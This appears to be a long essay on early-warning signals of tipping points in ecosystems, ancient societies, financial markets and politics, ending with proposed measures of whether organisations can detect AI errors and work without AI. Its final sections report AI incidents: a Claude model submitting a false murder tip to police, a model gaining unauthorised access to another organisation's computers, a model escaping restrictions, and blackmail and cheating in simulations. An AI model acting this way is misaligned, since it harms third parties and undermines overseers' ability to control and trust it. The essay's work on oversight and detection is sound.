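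The most direct way to find the return rate is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which an aquatic population recovered more and more slowly from small disturbances as it neared a transition. This is hard to do with a whole forest, but weather, disease and chance constantly disturb every ecosystem. Scheffer and colleagues explain that slow recovery should change the resulting fluctuations in two ways.

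One change is a rise in autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. If a lake recovers slowly, much of yesterday's disturbance is still there today. With a return rate of q and a time Δt between measurements, the autocorrelation is e^(−qΔt). If Δt is 1, the autocorrelation rises from about 0.14 when m is 0 to 0.59 when m is 0.35.

The other change is a rise in variance, which measures how widely the state fluctuates. New disturbances arrive before old ones have faded, so their effects add up. If random shocks act continuously, with a variance of s per unit of time, the variance of the state is s/(2q), so it becomes about 3.8 times as large when q falls from 2 to 0.53. The size of the increase depends on how the shocks arrive. With one shock just before each measurement, the same fall in q would make the variance only about 1.5 times as large.

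| Driver m | Return rate | Autocorrelation | Variance compared with m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 3.8 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

Most of the change comes late. When m is 0.2, the system is more than halfway to its threshold of 0.385, but the variance is only 1.5 times its original value.

### Measuring the signals

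Suppose ecologists have 100 monthly measurements of the algae in a lake. They would usually look for slowing recovery like this:

1. They subtract the long-term trend and the seasonal cycle, because either can produce autocorrelation by itself.
2. They calculate the variance and autocorrelation of the first 50 months.
3. They move this window forward by one month, to months 2 to 51, and repeat the calculation until they reach the end.
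4. They test whether the 51 results tend to rise over time.

The usual test for a trend is Kendall's tau. Across all pairs of results, it is the share in which the later result is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A tau of 1 means the results always rise, and −1 means they always fall. Ecologists can also calculate the return rate from the autocorrelation, a, as −ln(a)/Δt.

Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 measurements, so the results can drift upward for a long time by chance. Careful researchers therefore repeat the analysis on artificial data that fluctuate similarly but have no threshold, and check whether the trend in the real data is stronger.

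The result can also depend on analysis settings that have no single right value. A long window gives steadier estimates but hides recent changes. Ecologists also subtract a smoothed trend from the data. If that trend follows the data too closely, subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations they are looking for, and if it follows too loosely, some of the original trend remains. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend trying many settings and reporting all the results, but they note that many studies report only one.

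Fluctuations may also become lopsided, or skewed. Near the threshold, the border of the basin lies close to the stable state on one side, and the system recovers more slowly from that side. With m at 0.35, the fold equation returns x at a speed of 0.20 from a point 0.2 below the stable state, but at only 0.03 from a point 0.2 above it. The system therefore spends longer on the side nearer the border. Larger shocks can also increase skewness, so an increase does not prove that the driver has moved.

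Strong shocks may carry the system across the border and back several times before it settles in the new state, which ecologists call flickering. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a lake whose sediments show that it switched between clear and murky water for years before it stayed murky. Flickering may be easier to notice than a rise in autocorrelation, but it happens only when both states already exist and ordinary shocks can move the system between them, so there may be little time to act once it starts.

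### An experiment on a whole lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the signals by deliberately causing a shift in a lake. This was Peter Lake, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass, a species that eats other fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young bass as well.

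The small fish became scarcer and at times gathered in shoals, probably to avoid the bass. Larger water fleas became more common, and the amount of algae began to fluctuate. By mid-August 2010, Peter Lake had about as many small fish and as much plankton as a nearby lake that bass had dominated all along.

The researchers left that second lake alone and monitored both lakes daily for three summers. Since the lakes had the same weather, a change that appeared only in Peter Lake was unlikely to have an outside cause. The researchers calculated most of the signals from daily measurements of chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, over a 28-day window. In July 2009, the return rate in Peter Lake fell close to zero and the autocorrelation rose close to 1. The variance was also high for most of 2009 and early 2010. These signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete.

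This is unusually good evidence, because a model of the lake had predicted the signals and the experiment included a comparison lake. But the signals appeared after the shift had begun, so they were not a year's warning of its start. Carpenter and colleagues also did not identify the mechanism. They had expected algae and the animals that eat them to cycle during the shift, and these cycles could account for some of the variance. Conditions were also close to ideal, because the driver changed slowly compared with the plankton and measurements were very frequent. Carpenter has said that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring.

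Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether anyone could have reversed the shift after seeing the signals. A later experiment, described in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017), came close to testing this. Pace and colleagues gradually added nutrients to a lake until the signals passed preset limits, then stopped. The algae soon declined, while a lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. The signals came early enough in this case, but the researchers had complete control over the added nutrients and could stop adding them at once.

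### What 229 studies reported

To see how the signals had performed elsewhere, Dakos and colleagues searched two decades of research on ecosystems, climate, health, physical systems and society. They found 229 papers that had tested at least one signal on real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success, 3.4% reported failure, 24.7% had mixed results and 4.8% were inconclusive.

Dakos and colleagues warn against taking the success rate at face value. Many of the tests used simple systems or controlled laboratory conditions. Journals are also more likely to publish positive results, and researchers used different statistical methods and standards of proof. Above all, most studies looked back at shifts already known to have happened.

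Researchers who study only ecosystems that have already shifted can find a warning sign where there was none. Suppose 1,000 lakes are all equally far from a threshold, and an unlucky run of storms tips ten of them into a murky state. A researcher who studies only those ten may find that their fluctuations grew just before the shift. But the large fluctuations caused the shift and were not a sign that the lakes had become less able to recover. The researcher also can't tell how often the same signals appear in lakes that don't shift.

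The review gives another reason to suspect that the reported success rate is too high. Dakos and colleagues counted 65 different signals, 44 of which appeared in only one paper. The least-used signals were generally successful, while common ones such as variance and autocorrelation had results ranging from success to failure. Signals designed for a particular system may work better there, but researchers may also be more likely to publish a new signal if it worked the first time.

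### A test that included stable lakes

O'Brien and colleagues avoided part of this problem by including lakes that had not undergone critical transitions. They classified the histories of nine lakes and assembled 286 records of particular groups of plankton. Of these, 44 came before a critical transition and 242 did not. They then tested how often each method classified these records correctly. The test was fairly generous because they prepared the data for each method in whatever way best detected real transitions.

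The best method combined several groups of plankton and used a window that grew as new data arrived. It was right about 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Applying the same kind of window to one group at a time was right 57% of the time with monthly data and 67% with yearly data. The margins of error for all four results include 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The other methods were generally no better than chance, and the usual moving window was right only 29% of the time when applied to single groups in yearly data.

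Signals that were good at detecting transitions usually also raised many false alarms. The clearest example was EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated data. One version detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but raised false alarms on 80% of the other records. If those rates applied to all 286 records, it would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. Only 17% of its alarms would be correct, little better than picking records at random, since 15% of them came before a transition. Another version, trained on rescaled data, raised far fewer false alarms but detected only 12% of the transitions.

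These results are much worse than those in the review by Dakos and colleagues. Lakes should also be a good place to look for the signals, since Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes think theory supports them most strongly in shallow lakes. But several of the nine lakes are deep. O'Brien and colleagues classified only four of their 18 cases as critical transitions, and they describe even those classifications as a best guess. They also judged whole lakes partly from individual groups of plankton, some of which may never show slowing recovery.

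The study is therefore good evidence that people can't trust the signals when they apply them to whatever data they have, but weaker evidence against using them on a well-understood lake with the right measurements. O'Brien and colleagues recommend measuring loss of stability in general, without assuming that a critical transition is coming. Dakos and colleagues suggest another modest use, comparing similar ecosystems and giving priority to those that recover most slowly.

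### Machine learning

EWSNet may have done badly because it learned from simulations that differed from the lakes. Its developers recommend adapting it to each lake, but O'Brien and colleagues did not, partly because they wanted to know whether it worked without being adapted. Adapting it requires a good enough model of the lake, and ecologists who already have one might learn just as much from that model.

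Another approach is to train a system on real events. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe one trained on over 54,000 hospital admissions to predict circulatory failure in intensive care. It gave early warning of 90% of cases, with far fewer false alarms than ordinary monitors. It performed worse when researchers applied it to a different group of patients without recalibrating it. Ecologists rarely have records of thousands of similar collapses, although satellites may eventually provide them for forests or dry grasslands.

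The 2026 review describes machine learning as promising but concludes that the field's biggest weakness is still its reliance on past events. The remedy is to choose the method and alarm level in advance, then wait to see what happens. Few researchers have done this outside controlled experiments.

### Shifts that come without warning

The simplest reason for a missed warning is a sudden shock. In the fold equation with m at 0, the return rate stays at 2 until a large enough push carries the system out of its basin. Many coral reefs have changed in roughly this way, after a marine heatwave killed much of the coral. A shift in one ecosystem can also act as a shock to another, so people who monitor only the second may see nothing unusual beforehand.

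A driver can also change too fast, relative to how quickly the system responds, for warning signals to develop. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) simulated four simple systems with thresholds, including a lake and a harvested population. In the harvesting model, autocorrelation rose significantly in about 90% of runs when the system responded quickly, but in only about 40% when it responded a fifth as fast. Each run had 2,500 measurements before the shift, far more than most ecologists have. Making the driver change eight times as fast also weakened the signals, partly because it left less time for measurements.

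One reason is that the moving window has to contain many small recoveries under roughly constant conditions. If a forest takes 50 years to recover from a disturbance and its climate changes greatly in 30, no window can do this. Van der Bolt and colleagues therefore doubt that existing records can show whether slow parts of the climate, such as ice sheets, are losing resilience.

Researchers disagree about whether recovery slows before a system tips because its driver changes too fast. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes say it does not, while Dakos and colleagues say it could. The earlier equation for this kind of tipping, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, suggests that the answer depends on how the driver speeds up. If the driver λ rises at a steady rate r, small disturbances fade at a rate of 2√(μ − r). With μ at 1, this return rate drops from 2 when the driver is constant to 1 when r is 0.75, and to zero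 when r reaches 1. Recovery would therefore slow if the driver accelerated gradually, but there would be no such warning if r jumped from 0 to 1.5.

In some models, recovery speeds up before a shift. This can happen when the basin of attraction narrows and its sides steepen. Variance and autocorrelation then fall, and someone watching for a rise would think the system was getting safer. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend looking for changes in both directions unless a good model of the ecosystem predicts the direction.

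### False alarms

Recovery can also slow during a change that is smooth and easy to reverse. In the equation dx/dt = m + kx − x³, there is no fold when k is negative, so the system returns to its old state if m returns to its old value. With k at −0.1, the return rate still falls from 2.9 when m is −1 to 0.1 when m is 0, then rises back to 2.9 when m is 1. Variance would be about 29 times as large when m is 0 as at either end.

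An ecosystem's variance can rise even if its recovery hasn't slowed, because variance is proportional to the size of the shocks as well as to the recovery time. If the weather becomes twice as variable, the variance may double while the return rate stays the same. Since 2005, the Amazon has had three droughts of a kind people used to expect only once a century. Dakos and colleagues suggest checking whether rainfall has changed in the same way as the forest. This test is imperfect because the forest recycles moisture and so influences its own rain.

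Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite research which found that fishing makes a fish population more variable even if the population is not close to collapse. A rise in variance might therefore mean only that boats are catching more fish, and not that collapse is near.

Better equipment can also cause a false alarm. Suppose a forest's true autocorrelation is 0.5 and an old satellite sensor adds random errors with the same variance as the forest's own fluctuations. The measured autocorrelation is then 0.25. If a new sensor cuts the variance of the errors by nine-tenths, the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.45, although the forest has not changed. The measured variance falls at the same time, which helps identify the false alarm, since slowing recovery would usually raise both variance and autocorrelation.

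### Too few measurements

Many ecological records are too short or too sparse to show whether recovery has slowed. With 50 measurements in a window, the margin of error on an autocorrelation of 0.14 is about ±0.27. A real rise from 0.14 to 0.27, as when m goes from 0 to 0.2 in the fold equation, could easily go unnoticed. The lake records that O'Brien and colleagues used were typically 17 years long, so a window covering half of one would contain only eight or nine yearly values.

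If measurements are too far apart, taking them for longer does little to make autocorrelation a useful warning sign. If ecologists measured the fold system once every ten units of time, its autocorrelation would be below 0.01 whether m was 0 or 0.35, because the system would have recovered almost completely between measurements. Variance would still rise, but ecologists would need many measurements to be sure of the increase. Measuring a slow system every second is also pointless, because each value just repeats the last.

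Species in the same lake can differ in how clearly they show slowing recovery, and the best one to watch depends on how the species affect each other. Ecologists can identify that species with a good model of the lake, but most lakes have no such model.

### Whether the next state can be left

Even a correct warning describes only the present state, because the return rate depends on conditions close to that state. The chance of recovering after a shift depends on the state the system would enter next. In the fold equation, the return rate is 0.19 when m is 0.38. If m rises slightly further and causes a shift, it has to fall below −0.385 to reverse the shift. In the smooth equation with k at −0.1, the return rate drops lower, to 0.1, but the system is easier to restore because reversing the change in m is enough.

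After a shift, recovery becomes fast again. As m passes 0.385, the fold system moves to its upper state, where the return rate is about 3. The unwanted state is then well established, though someone who looked only at the return rate might think the danger had passed.

If managers then reduced the driver, slowing recovery would be good news, because it would mean the unwanted state was weakening. The return rate would fall to 2 at m = 0 and to 0.53 at m = −0.35. If m could not go below −0.2, the rate would stop falling at 1.32, and managers would have to change the system directly to restore the old state. The return rate could help managers decide whether further cuts were worth making, but they can measure it only after the shift has happened.

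## Slowing recovery as a warning sign in societies and markets

Nobody measures a society's trust in its institutions every day, the way ecologists could measure the algae in Peter Lake. Researchers who look for slowing recovery in societies have to use whatever records exist, such as building timber, share prices and expert ratings of democracy.

### Eight centuries of Pueblo building

*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) is a study of maize farmers who lived in what is now the south-western United States between about AD 500 and 1300. Archaeologists have collected wood from their villages for a century, and the outermost ring of a beam shows the year the tree was felled. The number of trees felled each year is a rough record of construction. Construction grew for decades at a time and then fell steeply. Around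 the time of these drops, people left their settlements and took up new styles of pottery and architecture.

The researchers treat acceptance of the established way of life as a stable state. Elites defend it because they benefit from it. Other people may cling to houses and customs in which they have invested a lot, and few like to disagree with all their neighbours. A simple model describes the pressure to agree:

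Aₜ = tanh(P + cAₜ₋₁ + ε).

Here A is the average attitude, from −1 when everyone is content to 1 when everyone wants change. P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with others, and ε is a random shock such as a bad harvest. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c is above 1, the model has a fold. With c at 1.5, for example, the contented state disappears once P passes about 0.21. As P rises from 0 to 0.15, the average attitude moves only from −0.86 to −0.75, but its year-to-year autocorrelation rises from 0.39 to 0.65.

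Attitudes leave no direct trace, so Scheffer and colleagues assumed that unrest and insecurity would disturb construction. For each period of growth, they subtracted the long-term trend and calculated autocorrelation and standard deviation (the square root of the variance) in a moving window of 60 years, or 20 years for the two shortest periods. They ended each analysis just before construction collapsed.

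| Period | Did recovery slow? | Conditions for maize at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Basketmaker III | yes | poor, but some earlier years were worse |
| Pueblo I | yes | poor, but some earlier years were worse |
| Pueblo II | yes | building fell before the drought of the mid-1100s |
| Early Pueblo III, to 1217 | yes | unusually poor |
| Late Pueblo III, to the 1270s | no clear trend | sharply worse |

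The researchers compared the records with randomised versions and estimated that such a set of rising autocorrelations had about a 1 in 260 chance of occurring at random. Fluctuations also grew in the same four periods.

The researchers think success slowly undermined these societies. Villages grew, so people had to farm more distant fields and harvested less per person. Inequality increased, and there is separate evidence of growing violence towards the end of several periods. People may then have taken longer to recover from each drought or feud. The researchers also considered whether people had simply become more inclined to repeat what they did the year before, but that would probably not have made the fluctuations larger.

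The record shows no warning before the last collapse, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners area, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet, and moved south and south-east. The record for this period is short enough to hide a trend, but the researchers think outside causes, including the climate, were probably decisive. The clearest warnings came before the earlier collapses, from which these societies recovered and started building again.

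The researchers identified the collapses by eye and analysed only periods that ended in one, so the study can't show how often recovery slowed without a collapse. Growth in building might also have produced both trends by itself. Chance affects which beams survive, and it distorts the record more when there are few of them. For example, if the true rate of building fluctuates by about 30%, with an autocorrelation of 0.5, the measured autocorrelation would be about 0.16 with five surviving beams from a typical year and 0.41 with 50. The society's rate of recovery would be the same in both cases.

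### Do states become fragile with age?

If societies lose resilience as they age, older states should be easier to destroy. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 324 premodern states from around the world, using survival analysis, which measures what share of the states that reach a given age end soon afterwards. The risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed, then levelled off. In humans, by contrast, the risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The website Resilience reports that a second database, of 291 societies, gave similar results.

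The proposed causes include environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at the expense of the rest. One of the researchers, Tim Kohler, argues that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on what is already happening inside a society.

The databases may exaggerate the rise in risk. Wand (2024) warns in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that they may over-represent long-lived states. If half the states that fell within 20 years left no trace, young states would look safer than they were, and the risk could seem to rise with age even if it was constant. The risk may also level off simply because the most fragile states have already fallen.

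The study did not measure recovery from small disturbances, and the end of a state is not necessarily a disaster for its people. Even if the pattern is real, a government can't learn much about the next ten years from a risk that changes over two centuries.

### Stock market crashes

Financial records are much better, because stock exchanges have published prices every trading day for over a century. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined the Dow Jones index of American shares before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and four other American, German and British indices before the more recent crashes. Autocorrelation showed little or no upward trend before any crash, but variance generally rose.

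They infer that the markets were not approaching a threshold. Instead, the shocks may have grown until they pushed prices out of their basin of attraction. This would explain both results, because larger shocks raise the variance without changing the return rate.

Rising variance might still be a useful warning. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 strong rises. They counted seven as false alarms and matched the other nine to financial crises, but the matching was generous. One rise they count as a warning of the 1929 crash had ended by May 1927. Another began in December 1995, more than four years before the dot-com crash. An investor who sold then would have sold with the Dow near 5,100, but its lowest point after the crash was about 7,300. They also count a 1983 crisis in Israel, which had little to do with American shares.

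Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, tested six financial series before four crises: the 1987 crash, the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis. At first almost every trend looked statistically significant, but many pointed downwards. After the researchers allowed for the overlap between neighbouring windows, autocorrelation still rose significantly before the 1987 crash when they used 200 days of data, with a 4.5% probability of a trend that strong by chance, but that probability was 84% when they used 500 days.

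They ran 36 tests, using three statistics and two lengths of record for each series. At the usual 5% level, about two of the 36 should look significant by chance, and two were significant. Diks and colleagues showed that the other of these two results came from a change in the shape of the data, not from slowing recovery.

Their results for variability also depend on the length of the record. Before the 2008 crisis, the standard deviation of the main American index they used fell strongly in a 200-day record but rose strongly in a 500-day one.

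### When people act on a warning

Diks and colleagues suggest that the results may be weak because a shock caused the crash, or because one price carries too little information about a system with many parts. They also point out that markets are made up of people, or "atoms that can think".

Traders, unlike algae in a lake, can notice slow recovery and make money from it. If they knew that share prices always took a month to regain a 5% loss, they would buy at once, and prices would recover within a day. The signal would disappear even if investors were still borrowing recklessly and the market was becoming more fragile. Standard models of share prices also have no fixed level to which a price returns, so the autocorrelation of prices is already close to 1 in calm periods and has little room to rise before a crash.

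A public warning can set off a crash or a bank run. It can also prevent a crash if it leads regulators to make banks hold more capital, but then a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that uncertainty about whether a leader threatens democracy splits the people trying to defend it, separates them from the wider public and can discourage voters. A political warning system with many false alarms could add to this uncertainty and weaken the opposition it was meant to strengthen.

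### Democracy, protest and public opinion

Researchers have recently applied similar ideas to politics, but mostly without testing whether recovery slows before a crisis. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) used V-Dem's yearly ratings from 1900 to 2021 to follow how countries moved between autocracy and democracy. Countries' ratings often barely moved for years and then changed abruptly, as Chile's did in its 1973 coup. The kinds of regime that were stable also changed over time. In the early twentieth century, monarchies and colonies that were neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic could last for decades, but by mid-century regimes in this middle range were no longer stable.

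Uhlig and colleagues reproduced how far countries moved between 1990 and 2020 with a model in which each country stays put for a random time and then jumps a random distance. Nothing in the model changes before a jump, so a warning system would have nothing to detect. Real countries may still show warning signs that these broad statistics miss.

*Social Physics* (2026) reports that researchers have seen critical slowing down and similar signs in social media activity and polarised opinion. But researchers cannot always use such signs to forecast events. In *Signs of criticality in social explosions*, Beiró, Chung and colleagues (2024) analysed Twitter hashtags from four protest movements in Argentina, Spain and France. They found that a few hashtags usually became more dominant during a protest, and interpreted this as a sign that participants were strongly influencing one another. They chose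 protests that had already happened and compared the days of protest with the time before, so their method could not have predicted the protests.

A newer model includes a possible warning sign. Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, simulate 2,500 people who copy their neighbours, favour popular opinions and never return to one they have abandoned. One opinion dominates for a long time, slowly loses supporters and then gives way to another. The warning sign is fragmentation:

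Φ = 1/Σp²,

where p is the share of people who hold each opinion. If one opinion has 90% support and ten others have 1% each, Φ is about 1.2. If the leading opinion has 50% and five others have 10% each, it is 3.3. Fragmentation gives early warning of transitions in the simulation. Jochim and Bornholdt also compared the simulation with records of political violence in China, the United States and Europe, but those records don't include people's opinions, so they cannot show whether fragmentation rose first.

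Other models may show no slowing. *Engineering polarization* (2026) describes a model in which random disturbances eliminate political moderates, even though moderation would be stable without the disturbances.

### Has anyone warned before the event?

Guttal and colleagues came closest. Using data up to September 2015, they found rising variability in the NASDAQ index and in German shares, and wrote that a financial crisis could be approaching if the rise continued for a few months. Both markets fell in early 2016 but ended the year higher than they started. The warning was conditional and gave no threshold, so it is hard to judge as right or wrong. It also relied on variance, because the researchers had found no slowing before earlier crashes.

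Other methods have produced clearer political forecasts. In 2010, Peter Turchin predicted a decade of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He points to trends such as a growing number of graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt in *Social Tipping Points and Trend Reversals* (Turchin, 2011). American politics did become more turbulent, but one successful forecast doesn't show how often the method fails.

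In 2010, Jack Goldstone and others published a statistical model that identified countries at risk of political instability, especially partial democracies divided into hostile factions. It worked well for 1995 to 2004, but its accuracy then fell significantly, according to PoliSciData. The causes of instability seem to have changed. A warning system for AI would have the same problem, because AI could create forms of dependence that no earlier society has experienced.

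No one appears to have published a definite forecast of a society's collapse based on slowing recovery, so the method has no track record.

### What the tests justify

Some of the obstacles found in lake studies are worse in societies. Thirty years of yearly democracy ratings allow a window of about 15 measurements, so an autocorrelation of 0.14 has a margin of error of about ±0.5. Researchers can't run experiments that push some countries towards collapse and keep identical ones as controls. With few cases and many possible indicators, they can also easily find an indicator that rose by chance before the events they already know about.

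Institutions can also hide weakness by dealing quickly with every small disturbance. Police can end each protest within hours however angry people are, and a central bank can speed up each recovery by rescuing lenders after every scare, while debts keep growing. Autocracies that look stable for decades sometimes collapse suddenly, and *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (2024) gives the Soviet Union as the most prominent example. Others do last, and *Political science meets physical science* describes research suggesting that regimes born in revolutions endure because they eliminate rival elites and keep people from organising. Fast recovery could therefore mean either that a regime is secure or that it is hiding its problems.

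The evidence justifies treating slower recovery in a modern society as a reason to look for a cause. If courts take longer to clear each new surge in cases, someone should find out why, whether or not a threshold is near. The evidence does not support predicting when a collapse will happen or how likely it is. Fast recovery also does not show that a society is safe, since the last Pueblo collapse and most of the financial crashes came without reliable signs of slowing.

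As in ecology, researchers could start building a track record by fixing their method and a time limit in advance. If two in every 100 countries had a political breakdown each year, tracking 100 countries for ten years would provide about 20 cases. Sealing the forecasts until the time limit would stop people from reacting to them and spoiling the test, but it would also mean withholding warnings that might be correct.

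## What could be monitored, and how much warning it would give

A hospital can test how well it would cope without AI by switching its AI off for an afternoon. Its managers would know what the disturbance was and when it began, whereas nobody knows this for most fluctuations in a country's records. But so far researchers have mostly proposed measuring how much people rely on AI, which doesn't show whether they could stop.

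### Measures that researchers have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for each area where they fear people could lose influence. In the economy, they would track AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much popular content people still create and how many people have close relationships with AI. Their political measures include AI's role in courts and security forces, and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. They would also watch for effects that cross from one area to another, such as AI taking part in lobbying.

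Most of these numbers would rise in any society that used AI heavily, including one that could easily go back to doing without it. If AI wrote half of all popular songs, musicians might still know how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list as an open question how to tell helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement.

In March 2026, Thomä and Caldecott launched another list from Oxford, Silicon Boundaries, named after the "planetary boundaries" that environmental scientists propose for pressures such as climate change. Version 0.1 has nine categories, from shared reality to environmental sustainability, and over thirty individual boundaries, but no thresholds. One diagram shows the 1.5°C limit on global warming beside screen time, digital services and computing power, which have question marks in place of limits. In early December 2026, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon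 Boundaries* page listed 45 boundaries in nine categories, but the framework was still at version 0.1 and its developers had yet to identify the thresholds.

Thomä and Caldecott define a boundary as the point where AI's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits. A society could cross this boundary and later retreat, so it is not necessarily a point of no return. They also say that better regulation or training can move a boundary. This is plausible, but it makes the boundaries hard to test, because anyone who predicted a harm that didn't occur could say the boundary had moved.

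The list includes AI systems that no single person or organisation can switch off, such as agents that run on a blockchain (a shared record kept on many computers). These systems bear directly on recoverability, and regulators could count them without knowing any threshold.

Five other measures would also test whether people can still correct course:

| Measure | What to record | Who has the data | How often |
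|---|---|---|---|
| Work without AI | Unaided accuracy, and time to restart a service | Employers and professional bodies | Quarterly |
| Error correction | Time from an AI error to its detection and reversal | AI developers and their customers | Monthly |
| Changing supplier | Cost and days to move a task to another AI, or to people | Buyers of AI | Yearly |
| Human decisions | Share of wrong AI recommendations that people reject | Organisations and their auditors | Monthly |
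| Public control | Share of wrong official decisions that appeals reverse, and whether elections change policy | Courts, regulators and researchers | Quarterly, and after each election |

### Drills without AI

In a drill, staff do their normal work with the AI off, and observers record how accurate the work is and how long staff take to restore an acceptable service. Other fields do something similar. Airline pilots regularly have to handle engine failures in a simulator, and many hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its own servers at random, so that engineers discover weaknesses while they are at work and ready to fix them.

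A bad result can be a false alarm. As in the experiment with fraction problems, people may do worse just after losing AI because they are annoyed or out of rhythm. A ward may also happen to get harder cases that day. Observers can reduce both problems by letting staff settle in first and testing them on past cases with known correct answers.

A good result can be misleading too. If managers announce the date, they may put their best people on duty. A single ward can also borrow staff from the rest of the hospital, which would be impossible in a national outage. Some drills should therefore be unannounced and cover several departments at once, with the AI on standby in case patients are in danger.

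A one-day drill each quarter would take up 1.6% of a year with 250 working days. If staff got through half their usual work on those days, the hospital would lose 0.8% of its annual output. Drills might also harm real patients. Based on results for the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, doctors might miss growths in about three patients during a drill with 100 patients. Using old cases would avoid this harm but would not show how long a real service takes to restart.

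Four days of mandatory practice a year would be enough to detect a loss of skill, but preventing it would probably take far more frequent practice.

### How long errors go unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, Claude filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the October date.

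The false tip did no apparent harm, because the website had marked it as spam and nobody had forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal impact. But the tip sat in the website's records for almost three months, and the police learned about it only from the company responsible.

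In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computers during a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search of about 141,000 records missed the incident, which staff found in August. A later search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious. By contrast, when a model escaped its restrictions in September, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes.

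A better search can make a company's average delay in finding errors look worse. Suppose a company has found ten errors, each after one day, and a new search then turns up one that is 200 days old. The average delay rises from 1 day to about 19.

Auditors can plant harmless errors to better estimate what share of the AI's errors staff catch. If they plant 50 and staff find 30, staff are catching about 60%. If staff also find 12 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 20 in total, with eight still hidden. This assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones, so auditors should copy mistakes the AI has made.

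Public incident databases are a weaker source. The OECD's database includes *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), an entry about blackmail and cheating in simulations, which harmed nobody. A rising count could therefore mean that researchers are running more tests or journalists are paying more attention.

One error is also a reason to look for others. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of AI agents at work and found that recent errors helped predict later ones. The result is exploratory, and one of their two tests had only 52 errors to predict. They then modelled when a person should take over from an AI, balancing the risk of further errors against the burden of checking and of switching control. In their simulations, a policy that responded to recent errors did better than leaving either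 the person or the AI in charge throughout. The model assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly, and Yan and colleagues note that if detection is slow, errors can pile up before anyone takes over.

### The cost of changing supplier

A company that can replace its AI supplier within a week is well placed to refuse a price rise or abandon a faulty product. But changing suppliers can get easier while doing without AI gets harder, so the company should separately measure how hard it is to move a task to another AI and how hard it is to give the task back to people.

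Contracts and invoices give some of this information, but estimates of an untried move can be far off. A company would learn more by moving 5% of a task each year, half to a rival AI and half to its own staff. The first trial is likely to be expensive because staff have to write new instructions and tests, so an alarm should be based on later trials. A new privacy law could also raise the cost of switching without making the company more dependent on its supplier.

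### Who makes the decisions

The share of decisions that a person signs is easy to count, but some people sign everything the AI recommends. The share of recommendations that people reject is also hard to interpret, because it can fall when the AI improves or when people stop checking. Suppose an AI is wrong about 10% of benefit claims, and officials catch every mistake. If its error rate falls to 2%, careful officials will reject only 2% of its recommendations, but officials who have stopped reading them will also reject very few.

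Planted errors can distinguish these cases. If officials rejected 45 of 50 deliberately wrong recommendations last year and only 20 of 50 this year, they are losing control, whether or not the AI's accuracy has changed. When officials accept a planted error, someone must intercept it before it affects a real claimant.

The organisation also has to define "consequential decision" in advance, for example as any decision that costs over $1 million or affects someone's liberty. Otherwise it could make its record look better by changing the definition. Even a fixed spending threshold can miss a large programme if AI approves it as thousands of small payments.

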